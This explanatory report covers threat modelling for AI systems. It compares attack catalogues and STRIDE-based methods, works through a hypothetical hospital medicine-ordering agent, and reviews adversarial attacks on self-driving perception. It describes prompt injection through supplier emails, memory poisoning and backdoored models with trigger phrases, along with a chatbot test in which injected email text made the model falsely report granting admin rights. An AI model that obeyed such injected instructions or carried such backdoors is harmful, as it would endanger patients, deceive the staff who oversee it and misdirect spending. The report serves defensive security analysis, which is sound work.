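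Translating the threat from NIST's taxonomy to OWASP's list for language-model applications can lose important information. NIST's Backdoor Poisoning becomes OWASP's Data and Model Poisoning. An analyst translating it back would find eight NIST identifiers with "poisoning" or "backdoor" in their names, and the OWASP title doesn't indicate which was the original. The translation also omits that the attacker must act at both the image supplier and the car's camera. A security control at either place might stop the attack.

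Cisco's entry could lead to a different mistake, because the first sub-technique that Chang and colleagues list under Training Data Poisoning is "Knowledge Base Poisoning". A knowledge base is usually a set of documents that a model retrieves at run time, such as the invoice agent's supplier records. In NIST's terms, someone who changes those records has resource control and attacks the running system. An analyst who matched the entries by name would search the tuning data for a false bank account number and never check the supplier records. The remedies also differ, since correcting a record takes a minute, while a model that has learned the wrong number may need retraining.

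Chang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own framework, which assigns each technique to one objective even though many techniques serve several. NIST's index avoids this by repeating entries. Prompt Injection, for example, appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The repetition makes threats harder to count, but an analyst who cares only about privacy will still find Prompt Injection.

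A team that has to use several catalogues can record how each pair of entries is related, for example "same", "broader", "narrower" or "overlaps", and keep the original identifiers. A reader can then see that LLM04 is broader than NISTAML.023 and check the NIST entry for details.

### What catalogues leave out

No catalogue can give the probability of an attack on a particular system. The number of successful attacks per year on a component is roughly

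n × r × s

where n is the number of attempts, r is the proportion that reach the component, and s is the proportion of those that then succeed. ATLAS's "realised" level shows that all three were above zero for some target. In a different system, r could be zero. For example, a malicious invoice cannot reach an agent that reads only a company's internal timesheets.

Research papers can also give a misleading idea of what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers looked at 4,600 samples that the detector could not classify with confidence and found 100 that somebody had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, blurred or masked images rather than calculating the best change to make, as in the formula for evasion given earlier. The study does not give a general rate of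 attack, because it covered only samples that were difficult to classify.

Catalogues also leave out the consequences for safety. For example, Vassilev and colleagues class one attack on software that detects intrusions in industrial plants as availability poisoning. Engineers often retrain this software on recent plant data, and an attacker who imitates corrupted sensor signals during retraining can make it ignore a real attack later. Whether the missed attack would stop a conveyor belt or burst a chemical tank depends on the plant, and the label "availability" doesn't indicate which. NIST's taxonomy deliberately does not cover how organisations should make decisions about such risks, and it recommends no acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use.

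NIST also excludes unintended failures and conventional cyberattacks on the computers that run a model. Both can be threats in the broad sense used here, so an analyst has to find them in other sources.

Finally, a catalogue cannot contain attacks that nobody has recorded. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks. NIST's taxonomy also draws on research, but it does not claim to be complete, and it counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Some attacks might never be recorded. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others on mathematically undetectable backdoors, and if these prove practical, a victim may have nothing to report.

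### Starting from the design

The alternative is to go through a diagram of the system and ask what could go wrong at each part, for example using the six STRIDE categories. For the invoice agent, an analyst would ask who could tamper with the supplier records. Suppose suppliers can update their own bank details through a web form, and the agent uses whatever details are in the records without checking them. A thief with one supplier's password could then redirect that supplier's payments without attacking the language model. ATT&CK covers stolen passwords, but no catalogue would include the fact that this agent relies on unchecked data from the form.

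Working from the design also makes the consequences easier to see, because the diagram already shows the route from the supplier records to the bank. The same questions can help identify possible accidents. If the form cuts off the last digit of a long account number, the payment could go astray even if nobody is trying to steal it.

Design analysis also has a weakness, because it depends on the diagram and on what the analyst already knows. An analyst who had never heard of adversarial stickers might ask whether an attacker could tamper with a car's camera cable, but not whether the attacker could alter road signs.

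The two approaches therefore work best together. Starting with the design keeps a list of known attacks from narrowing the search, and the team can then check each component against the catalogues. An entry may apply only in part. For example, if an agent has no long-term memory, Memory and Context Poisoning could still affect what it reads during a session. A threat that the team finds in the design belongs in the mapping even if none of the catalogues include it.

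## How is a threat assigned to a component?

A team that has a diagram of its system and a list of threats can assign the threats to components by working through the diagram with a set of threat categories, by starting from what it most needs to protect, or by using a published table that already pairs threats with components and security controls. These three procedures can give different mappings of the same system.

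### An agent that orders medicines

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to reorder medicines. The agent's program reads stock levels from a database, and suppliers' price lists and shortage notices from an inbox. It sends these, along with notes from its memory, such as a supplier's new pack size, to a language model that another company runs. The model replies with a draft order and a short summary. The program passes the draft to an ordering tool and the summary to a pharmacist, and the tool sends the order once the pharmacist approves it.

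A diagram of this system has eight parts, counting the suppliers, and nine flows:

| Flow | Route | What passes | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers to inbox | Price lists, notices | Supplier and hospital |
| 2 | Inbox to agent program | The same documents | None |
| 3 | Stock database to agent program | Stock levels | None |
| 4 | Agent program to language model and back | Prompts and replies | Hospital and model company |
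| 5 | Agent program to memory and back | Notes | None |
| 6 | Agent program to ordering tool | Draft order | Agent and a tool that can spend money |
| 7 | Agent program to pharmacist | Summary | Agent and a person with authority |
| 8 | Pharmacist to ordering tool | Approval | Anyone who can log in and the tool |
| 9 | Ordering tool to suppliers | Final order | Hospital and supplier |

The boundaries on flows 6 and 7 are easy to miss because the agent belongs to the hospital. But the agent has read suppliers' documents, so a draft or summary may repeat a supplier's false statement or reflect a supplier's hidden instruction. A note in memory may have the same problem weeks later, even though flow 5 never leaves the hospital's computers.

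No Starch Press' *AI Threats* sorts the parts of an AI system into zones of low, medium and high trust. In one example, users reach a model through a web browser, and the model and its database are in the high-trust zone, where defenders can reasonably assume the data are accurate. The pharmacy could trust its stock database this much, but not the model's replies, because they depend on what suppliers write.

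### By category

To apply STRIDE, an analyst asks whether each of the six categories could apply to each part and flow. The analyst records who could carry out each possible threat and what would follow, and gives a reason for each category ruled out. The pharmacy's 17 parts and flows give 102 questions. Microsoft's early table, which leaves out some categories for some kinds of part or flow, would reduce the number to 58.

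Some of the questions lead quickly to threats. A thief could spoof the pharmacist by using the pharmacist's password to approve an order. The pharmacist could repudiate a costly mistake by denying having approved it, if the hospital has no log to settle the matter. A member of staff could steal medicine and tamper with the stock database to hide the theft. The agent would then order nothing, because the database shows a full shelf.

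Threats to the language model are harder to assign. An analyst checking for tampering might consider only who can overwrite the model's files, but a stranger could also change the model's behaviour by publishing web pages that the model company later uses as training data. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) argues that STRIDE makes such risks difficult to identify because machine learning and language models came into practical use only recently. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. This category should remind analysts to consider prompt injection, but unlike the other six, it does not correspond to a particular security property.

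Two other methods keep the six categories and reinterpret them for machine learning. Confusingly, both have the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, redefine the security property behind each category. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, replace each category with a typical attack on an AI system:

| STRIDE category | Property in the 2022 method | Attack in the 2026 method |
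|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The model's output verifiably came from the model | A fake service poses as a trusted model |
| Tampering | No unauthorised party can change or add to information used in the model's life | Poisoning of the data or model |
| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that an output came from the model | Missing logs prevent anyone from tracing an output |
| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Repeated queries reconstruct training data |
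| Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Costly inputs exhaust computing power |
| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive outputs | Prompts get round the model's safety training |

The two methods can classify the same attack differently. If an attacker poisons the training data so badly that the model produces nonsense, Mauri and Damiani would classify this as denial of service, even if the model answers instantly, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz would classify it as tampering.

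Mauri and Damiani begin with what a machine-learning system uses and produces, such as raw data, labels and trained models. The analyst uses a form of failure analysis from safety engineering to ask how each could fail and which property the failure would violate. The violated property determines the STRIDE category. For example, changing enough labels makes them fail and violates their integrity, so the analyst records tampering.

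Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more exactly than the table suggests. Let F be a model trained on the training data, and F′ a model trained on the same data with one entry, e, replaced by a random one. The training data are confidential if, for every e, someone who observes F can learn no more about e than someone who observes F′. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new item by looking up the most similar training example, fails this test because it contains the training data. Yet Mauri and Damiani list only authenticity and integrity for labelled data, while they list all six properties for the deployed model. An analyst who relied on the list for labelled data would not ask whether those data could leak, though the question might come up later under the deployed model.

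A test of the method used a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. The analyst considered two ways of tampering with the system's training data: adding false readings and changing the labels on genuine ones. The devices that collect the readings also sign them, so the analyst could rule out false readings from elsewhere. But the energy company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures do not protect them. An analyst who had drawn the training data as one box marked "signed" would probably have missed the attack on the labels.

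Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz start from data flows. They mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram, apply their six attacks at each one, draw attack trees and choose security controls by risk score. They don't define the term precisely, but it seems to mean a boundary where a learned component may respond differently to the same input. Flow 4 in the pharmacy would be one. Passing a test there once would prove little, because the model might fail it the next time.

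Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. In one, an email caused the model to output a message that it had made an angry customer an administrator. They then stripped markup from the documents that the chatbot retrieved and put tags around customers' emails to separate them from instructions, and the success rate fell to 15%. In their analysis, they had correctly identified the emails as a dangerous entry point. They acknowledge, however, that they tested only one chatbot, in a test environment.

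None of the paper's six attacks covers evasion, such as putting stickers on a stop sign, which changes neither the training data nor the model. The paper does recommend a tool for testing evasion. Its version of spoofing includes a fake model but not a fake pharmacist, which the original STRIDE questions would cover if analysts asked them as well. To cover evasion, analysts also need to ask whether someone could choose an input that the model gets wrong.

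### By asset

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), starts from assets, the things that need protection. It sorts AI assets into eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings for the model's design and training), the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results of that testing or monitoring.

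They then describe nine capabilities that an attacker might gain over an asset. Four are ways of reading it: seeing all of it, seeing part of it, inferring something about it, or noticing only when the system uses it. Four are ways of writing to it: changing anything, making limited changes, influencing it through another asset, or contributing to it without being able to read it. The ninth is withholding the asset from those who need it.

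Considering the capability to contribute is especially useful when analysing agents. A supplier can carry out prompt injection just by providing a document, because the document becomes part of the prompt that the pharmacy's program sends to the model. Someone doing a conventional analysis might conclude that the prompt is safe from suppliers because suppliers cannot read or edit it.

The procedure has four main steps:

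1. At each stage of the system's life, list the assets and the capabilities that attackers could gain over them through known weaknesses.
2. For assets that come from outside, state which capabilities attackers may already have had, and justify any limits.
3. Break each known attack down into the least that an attacker needs over each asset.
4. Check whether the capabilities from steps 1 and 2 meet those needs.

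Write R(t) for the requirements of attack t, and C for all the capabilities from the first two steps. The attack is in scope if

for every r in R(t), some c in C satisfies r

A stronger capability satisfies a weaker requirement. For example, an attacker who can change anything in a dataset also meets the requirement of being able to contribute to it. When a requirement is not met, the analyst records which one and why, because unexplained blanks make many mappings hard to read.

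Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks offensive images in advertisements. To use a backdoor, an attacker must contribute to the filter's training data and later make limited changes to an image to add the trigger pattern. An attacker who cannot afford the advertising space cannot meet the second requirement.

The requirements from the image example would give the wrong answer for the pharmacy. A supplier can contribute text to the model's prompt, but in this scheme the ability to contribute does not imply the ability to make limited changes. An analyst who copied the requirements would therefore rule out a backdoor triggered by a phrase in a supplier's document. The attacker only has to add a phrase, so the second requirement for a language model should be "contribute". Teams that share lists of requirements need to check that the lists fit the kind of model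 in use.

The comparison can also wrongly put a threat in scope because, as published, it checks each requirement separately and not whether one attacker could meet them all. Suppose an employee of the model company could alter the training data, and an unconnected salesperson could send documents to the pharmacy. The comparison would put the backdoor in scope even if neither person had both kinds of access and knew the trigger. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise analysts to record capabilities separately for each kind of attacker. The team should then run the comparison once for each attacker and once for each pair that could plausibly work together.

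Step 2 deals with parts whose development the team cannot inspect. Assuming that an attacker had complete control over every outside part would put almost every attack in scope, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let analysts limit the assumption by citing records of where a part came from, the producer's reputation, or wide use and study by other people. For the pharmacy's model, an analyst might write: "Attackers may have contributed to the training data, because the company trains on public web pages. We assume they could not edit the finished parameters, because the company controls access to them." A good reputation is better evidence against edited parameters than against malicious training data, because even a careful company may train on pages that anyone can write.

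Much of the benefit comes when researchers publish a new attack, because the team can add the attack's requirements and repeat the comparison without analysing the whole system again. Someone working from an attack catalogue would have to trace each step of the new attack through the system, including parts that only a supplier can see. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues still recommend using both approaches.

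The worked examples are less convincing than the method. In one, an agent writes programs in Rust for a company, and an attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages. A prompt leads the agent to request the package without specifying the company's private collection, so the build tool downloads the attacker's version. The example shows how an attack can combine a prompt, a project file and a build command. However, it does little to test the scheme, because its assets include login credentials and command-line access, which are not among the eight types, and it mostly uses the terms "read" and "write" access instead of the nine capabilities.

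A separate paper with a similar title, *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), presents a tool called ThreatFinderAI. Study participants were asked to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform, and they generally found the tool usable. This is evidence for a different method and does not show that Intel's method works.

### By threat and element

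SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues, already does much of the assigning in a table with about 40 threats in rows and the framework's four system elements in columns. Each cell lists relevant security controls from NIST's general catalogue, and each row ends with a note on residual risk. An analyst finds the threat, reads across to the elements in the system, and uses a set of interview questions to check how the organisation applies each control. The questions for the same control often differ between elements.

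The row for "loss of models" covers an attacker who destroys or corrupts a model:

| Element | Controls |
|---|---|
| Environment | Access enforcement (AC-03), least privilege (AC-06), least functionality (CM-07), out-of-band channels (SC-37) |
| AI platform | Access enforcement (AC-03), separation of duties (AC-05), least privilege (AC-06), event logging (AU-02), access restrictions for change (CM-05) |
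| AI models | Access enforcement (AC-03), separation of duties (AC-05), least privilege (AC-06), event logging (AU-02), content of audit records (AU-03), access restrictions for change (CM-05), least functionality (CM-07), fail in a known state (SC-24), tainting (SI-20) |
| AI data | Least privilege (AC-06) |

Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need, and tainting means marking something so its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Most of the controls concern who can reach or change the model and what records they leave. The residual risk is that an insider with legitimate access could damage the model, or that nobody would notice the damage.

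The next row, "model poisoning", has only one control, supply chain controls and processes (SR-03), in the cell for AI models. Yet the row's description lists four ways an attacker could poison a model: changing the code, the objective function (the measure that training tries to improve), the model's parameters or the training data.

NIST's wording of the control, which CSF Tools' *SR-3* reproduces, requires an organisation to have a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in its supply chain. SAFE-AI's interview question is how the organisation tracks the chain of custody for its models. Tracking custody would help if somebody replaced a model's parameters between the supplier and the hospital. It would help less if the supplier had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because the custody record could be complete even though the model was poisoned.

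Tracking custody also wouldn't stop an employee from changing the parameters or training code after delivery. Least privilege and access restrictions for change would make that harder, but the SAFE-AI cell lists neither, even though the description in the same row recommends controlling access to models and data. NIST lets each organisation decide which systems and components SR-03 covers, so a hospital could also apply it to its own training work, though nothing in the SAFE-AI row suggests doing so.

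Other rows fill part of the gap. The row for loss of models includes both missing access controls, the row for data poisoning adds input validation and monitoring for AI data, and the note on residual risk refers readers to the row on insider threats. But an analyst who reads only the model poisoning row could report the threat as covered even if any employee of the hospital can overwrite the model.

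The row for indirect prompt injection (injection through a document or web page) has the opposite problem. It has several controls, including least privilege, monitoring and input validation, but all of them are under the AI platform. An analyst at the pharmacy would look at the agent program and the ordering tool, where these controls could work, but might overlook the pharmacist who reads the summary.

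When Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI, NIST had not adapted its catalogue of controls for AI. NIST began doing so with a concept paper in August 2025. A draft outline that NIST (2026) published in January covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. Teams that rely on SAFE-AI should expect to revise their mappings as NIST publishes its guidance.

### The completed mapping

Here are six rows from a possible mapping for the pharmacy:

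| Threat | Entry point | Affected part | Assumed attacker | Consequence | Security control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instruction in a shortage notice | Inbox | Language model, then draft order | Someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox | The agent leaves a medicine off the order and a ward runs out | A fixed program compares each draft with stock levels and usual demand | Changes too small for the program to flag |
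| 2. False note in memory | Inbox, then flow 5 | Memory | A dishonest sales representative | The agent keeps choosing a more expensive product | Each note records its source and expires after 30 days | A false note can last for 30 days |
| 3. Forged approval | Flow 8 | Ordering tool | A thief with the pharmacist's password | The hospital pays for medicines that the thief intercepts | A second login step on the pharmacist's phone | The thief tricks the pharmacist into confirming the login |
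| 4. Misleading summary | Inbox, then flow 7 | Pharmacist | Someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox | The pharmacist approves a medicine at ten times the usual strength | The ordering tool shows the pharmacist the actual order beside the usual one | A hurried pharmacist does not compare them |
| 5. Backdoored model | Model company's training data, then inbox | Language model | An employee of the model company with an accomplice at a supplier | A trigger phrase makes the agent stop ordering a medicine for the whole hospital | Test each new version of the model on past orders | Tests that lack the phrase reveal nothing |
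| 6. Altered stock count | Stock database | Draft order | A member of staff hiding a theft | The agent does not reorder and a ward runs out | Weekly counts by hand | A ward runs out between counts |

An analyst using STRIDE would probably find rows 3 and 6, because the procedure covers every part and flow, including those unrelated to AI. A pharmacist's password fits none of the eight AI asset types. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect a team to find such conventional weaknesses through its existing security analysis.

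The asset-centric method is more helpful for row 5 because it covers the model company's training data, which the diagram of the running system leaves out. SAFE-AI covers backdoors, but it does not require the analyst to record that the attacker must also get the trigger phrase into a document.

SAFE-AI can help identify threats that have no attacker. For example, one of its rows covers "excessive agency", where an AI component has more access or authority than its work requires. Using this row, the pharmacy might discover that its ordering tool can also cancel orders, which the agent never needs to do. Removing that function would limit the damage from a mistake as well as an attack. Other rows cover failed backups and missing software updates.

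None of the procedures leads directly to row 4. Microsoft's table does not cover deceiving a person, and neither SAFE-AI's four elements nor the eight asset types include people. Mauri and Damiani list "actors" as an asset category, but they work out failures only for data, models and artefacts such as hardware designs. The analyst has to record where the pharmacist's information comes from, as with the clerk who approves invoices.

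Filling in the rows side by side also shows which controls overlap. The fixed program in row 1 would catch a backdoored model that leaves a medicine off the order, but not an altered stock count, because the program reads the same database as the agent.

An analysis should describe the assumed attacker in enough detail for someone to challenge the assumption. No Starch Press summarises five classes of attacker from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The lowest is roughly one person with some professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000, while the highest has about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. RAND puts insiders in the third class, with criminal syndicates, because insiders' access makes up for their small budget. The staff member in row 6 would belong in this class, even though that attack takes no more skill than editing a number.

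### Scoring the risks

Teams often score each row to decide what to deal with first. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use a common formula:

R = L × I

Here L is likelihood and I is impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores of 20 or more are rated critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low. A likelihood of 1 means an attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, as with poisoning a model's parameters. A likelihood of 5 means automated tools exist and the attacker needs little expertise. The impact scale runs from a negligible loss of quality to a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of safety measures. It does not include injuries, so the hospital would have to define its own levels.

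The scores for rows 5 and 6 here are those before any controls. Changing a stock count is easy for a member of staff and might leave one ward short, so the team gives it a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, for a high score of 12. A backdoored model is very difficult to arrange but could affect the whole hospital, so it gets a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, for a low score of 5. On this scale, an attack with a likelihood of 1 cannot score more than 5, however many patients it harms.

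However, the scores are ordinal, so they rank the levels but do not measure the distances between them. An impact of 5 could be a thousand times worse than an impact of 3. The hospital could instead number its impact levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and keep the same order. The altered stock count would then score 4 × 100 = 400, and the backdoored model 1 × 10,000 = 10,000. This would reverse the priorities without any new information about either attack.

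Rough estimates in real units avoid this problem. Suppose the pharmacy expects two altered stock counts a year, each causing 20 missed doses, and one backdoored model every 40 years, causing 4,000. The expected numbers of missed doses per year are:

- altered stock count: 2 × 20 = 40
- backdoored model: 4,000 ÷ 40 = 100

If staff altered the count every month, the first figure would be 240 and the order would change again. The estimates are uncertain, but a colleague can question them more easily than a bare "4".

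Averaging scores can also hide a high damage rating. For the solar plants, Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the training data had the highest damage rating of their three threats, at 7, but its average was 4.4. Tampering with the model had a damage rating of 6 but a higher average, 5.2. All three threats were rated "medium" overall. Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and use them only for a quick first assessment.

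Scores can also make a control look more effective than it is. Before Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added defences to their chatbot, they gave prompt injection a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a score of 20. Afterwards they lowered the likelihood to 2, which halved the score to 10 and moved the risk from critical to medium. But 15% of attempts still succeeded. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who sends ten emails has a chance of at least one success of

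1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

That equals the success rate of a single attempt before the defences. The original "critical" label is also questionable, because according to the risk matrix's caption, the word applies only to scores above 20.

Some researchers have responded with more elaborate formulas. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to sort vulnerabilities into 29 groups. Its score puts likelihood and impact through a non-linear function that reflects aversion to risk, then adjusts the result for factors such as where the system operates and how exposed it is. It also uses simulations to estimate how the score might vary. The simulations could show the pharmacy how much its ranking depends on uncertain estimates, but not how often staff alter the stock count. The pharmacy could learn more about that by comparing its past hand counts with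 the database.

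## When does an attack on one component make a vehicle fail?

Stickers that make a detector miss a stop sign do not always make the car drive through the junction, because other parts of the car may correct the error or make it irrelevant.

The camera captures the sign in many frames as the car approaches, and a tracker keeps a record of the sign between frames. The stored map may also contain the sign, and a second sensor may detect an obstacle that the camera missed. The planner usually leaves some margin for error. The car can also miss the sign at first, as long as it detects it while there is still room to stop.

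### Tracking and braking distance

A tracker links detections of the same object from one frame to the next. It typically starts a track after the detector has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes the track after R frames in a row without it. In Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, H is 4 and R is 6, while one academic tracker waits 40 frames before deleting a track. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that the detector misses the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, and for 40 frames it is 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015.

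Braking distance determines when the sign has to stay hidden. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after

d = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and braking hard at 6 m/s² takes 15 metres to stop. If an attacker hides a stop sign until the car is closer than that, the car cannot stop in time, even if the detector finds the sign in every frame after that. The car can still stop if it is already tracking the sign at 15 metres, even if the detector missed it at 40.

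By 2023, most published attacks on stop signs had been shown only to make a detector miss the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three of these attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on a whole simulated car. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner, and standard steering and speed controllers.

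None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, although the most effective had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector. The attacks worked best at distances where success mattered least. For example, YOLO v3 still detected SIB's sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If frames are independent, the chance of six misses in a row at that distance is less than one in a million.

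The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over the nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for an ordinary sign is 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

The car was also more vulnerable to the same stickers when it braked gently. Stopping from 35 miles per hour takes about 20 metres with hard braking, but 36 metres with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s². When Wang, Luo and colleagues made the car brake gently, the original FTE attack caused it to fail to stop at the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system.

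### Designing an attack for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which makes two changes to existing attacks. The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. Earlier attackers prepared their patterns for all sizes equally, but a camera on a moving car films a sign at small sizes for much longer than at large ones. A sign of width L at distance D appears

s = fL / D

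pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v while the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames taken by the time the sign reaches size s is

F(s) = (η / v)(D₀ − fL / s)

Differentiating this gives ηfL / (vs²), so the number of frames at each size is inversely proportional to the square of the size. SysAdv weights the sizes in the same way when it generates the pattern.

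SysAdv's second change is to prepare the pattern for the distances that matter, which are those between the car's braking distance and the distance at which the detector starts to find the sign.

The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign, with ten runs for each figure:

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
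| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that the violation rate "increases by around 70%". This means percentage points, since the average rises from 0% to 72% and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The 10% figure needed an extra adjustment to the pattern. Changing only the sizes gave an average of 20%, and changing only the distances gave 28%.

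For pedestrians, the older attack, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, already led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore holds for stop signs under hard braking but not for every object.

SysAdv requires full knowledge of the detector, and the detectors in these tests are now old. The simulator deleted detections at random, frame by frame. On a real road, misses may cluster, for example while glare covers the sign. Clustered misses are more likely to make the tracker delete the sign's track.

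### Tests on commercial cars

The same three attacks were much less effective against commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024, presented February 2025) tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They treated the cars as black boxes and designed the attack patterns against two public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign three times each, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

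Of the 30 combinations, only two worked, both against the stop-sign recognition of one car, and those two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on other academic detectors.

With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would still fail every time in one case out of eight. The tests also checked only the dashboard, counting an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* that safety still relies on the driver up to level 2 of the car industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A missing symbol on the dashboard would cause a system-level failure only if the driver missed the sign too.

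Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its location, which likely explains the low success rate. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory, whereas a tracker usually drops a hidden object within three seconds.

This memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign must succeed every time, while one who wants the car to report a false sign needs to succeed only once:

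- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the attacker has about a 0.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 99.9% chance of faking one. When Wang, Xie and colleagues re-scored some older attacks to allow for memory, success rates fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew everything about the detector.

Memory cannot fully explain the results, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Speed may also matter, because a car moving at 5 miles per hour has many more chances to detect a sign than one moving at 35.

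### Attacks that cause delay

A detector can find every object correctly and still contribute to a crash if the result arrives too late. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that slows perception by overloading the tracker.

Earlier attacks flooded the detector with false objects, but detectors usually limit how many objects they report per frame, which also limits the delay. The number of tracks can still grow because the tracker keeps each lost object for R frames. If the detector reports up to N objects per frame, the tracker may hold up to R × N tracks and have to compare each with N new detections, which makes RN² comparisons. With invented values of N = 100 and R = 30, that is 300,000 comparisons per frame, against 10,000 for a tracker holding 100 tracks.

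SlowTrack divides the image into regions. It makes false objects appear in one region for just long enough to start new tracks, then does the same in the next. It makes the first objects reappear briefly before the tracker deletes their tracks, so the tracks accumulate.

With one common combination of detector and tracker, perception normally took about 21 milliseconds per frame. The two earlier attacks raised this to 199 and 411 milliseconds, and SlowTrack raised it to 1,082 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 14.5 metres in 1,082 milliseconds, which is almost the distance it needs to stop under hard braking.

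Ma and colleagues put the delays into a simulated car running Apollo. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car met a vehicle at a junction with a stop sign. The car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack, in 20% and 41% with the earlier attacks, and in none without an attack. The paper's introduction gives SlowTrack's rate as 70%, which does not match its table of results.

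Longer delays do not always lead to more crashes. A SlowTrack delay of 621 milliseconds on one tracker led to crashes in 80% to 90% of runs, while an earlier attack that delayed another tracker by 3,195 milliseconds led to crashes in half. The figures are therefore better for comparing attacks than for predicting crashes.

SlowTrack changed the pixels of recorded video, and Ma and colleagues left open whether it would work on a road. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector to cast patterns into driving scenes and filmed them from a moving car's viewpoint. Under this attack, perception took 2.5 seconds on average, long enough for a car to travel more than 33 metres at 30 miles per hour.

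### Several sensors

Many cars combine data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. This is called sensor fusion, and it can reduce the effect of an error in one sensor, depending on how much weight each sensor has. Suppose a car estimates its position by giving its satellite receiver a weight of 0.9 and its other sensors a combined weight of 0.1. False satellite signals that place the car 10 metres from its true position would shift the estimate by 9 metres. If the receiver's weight were 0.2, they would shift it by only 2 metres.

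Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew a graph for each attack showing how it could lead to physical harm. Each link in a graph has a condition, such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion", and if the condition is false, the attack cannot cause harm by that path. Other conditions concern how precise the error is, how many frames it lasts and how close to the car it appears. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences.

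The graphs also show that later components can make an attack stronger. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar to make it detect a vehicle that isn't there. The false vehicle has to be close to make the car brake hard, but creating one within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult. Zhang and colleagues think it is more feasible to create a false vehicle further away and make it appear to move. The tracker turns patchy detections into a steady track, and the prediction software extends the false vehicle's path into the car's own, so the planner brakes.

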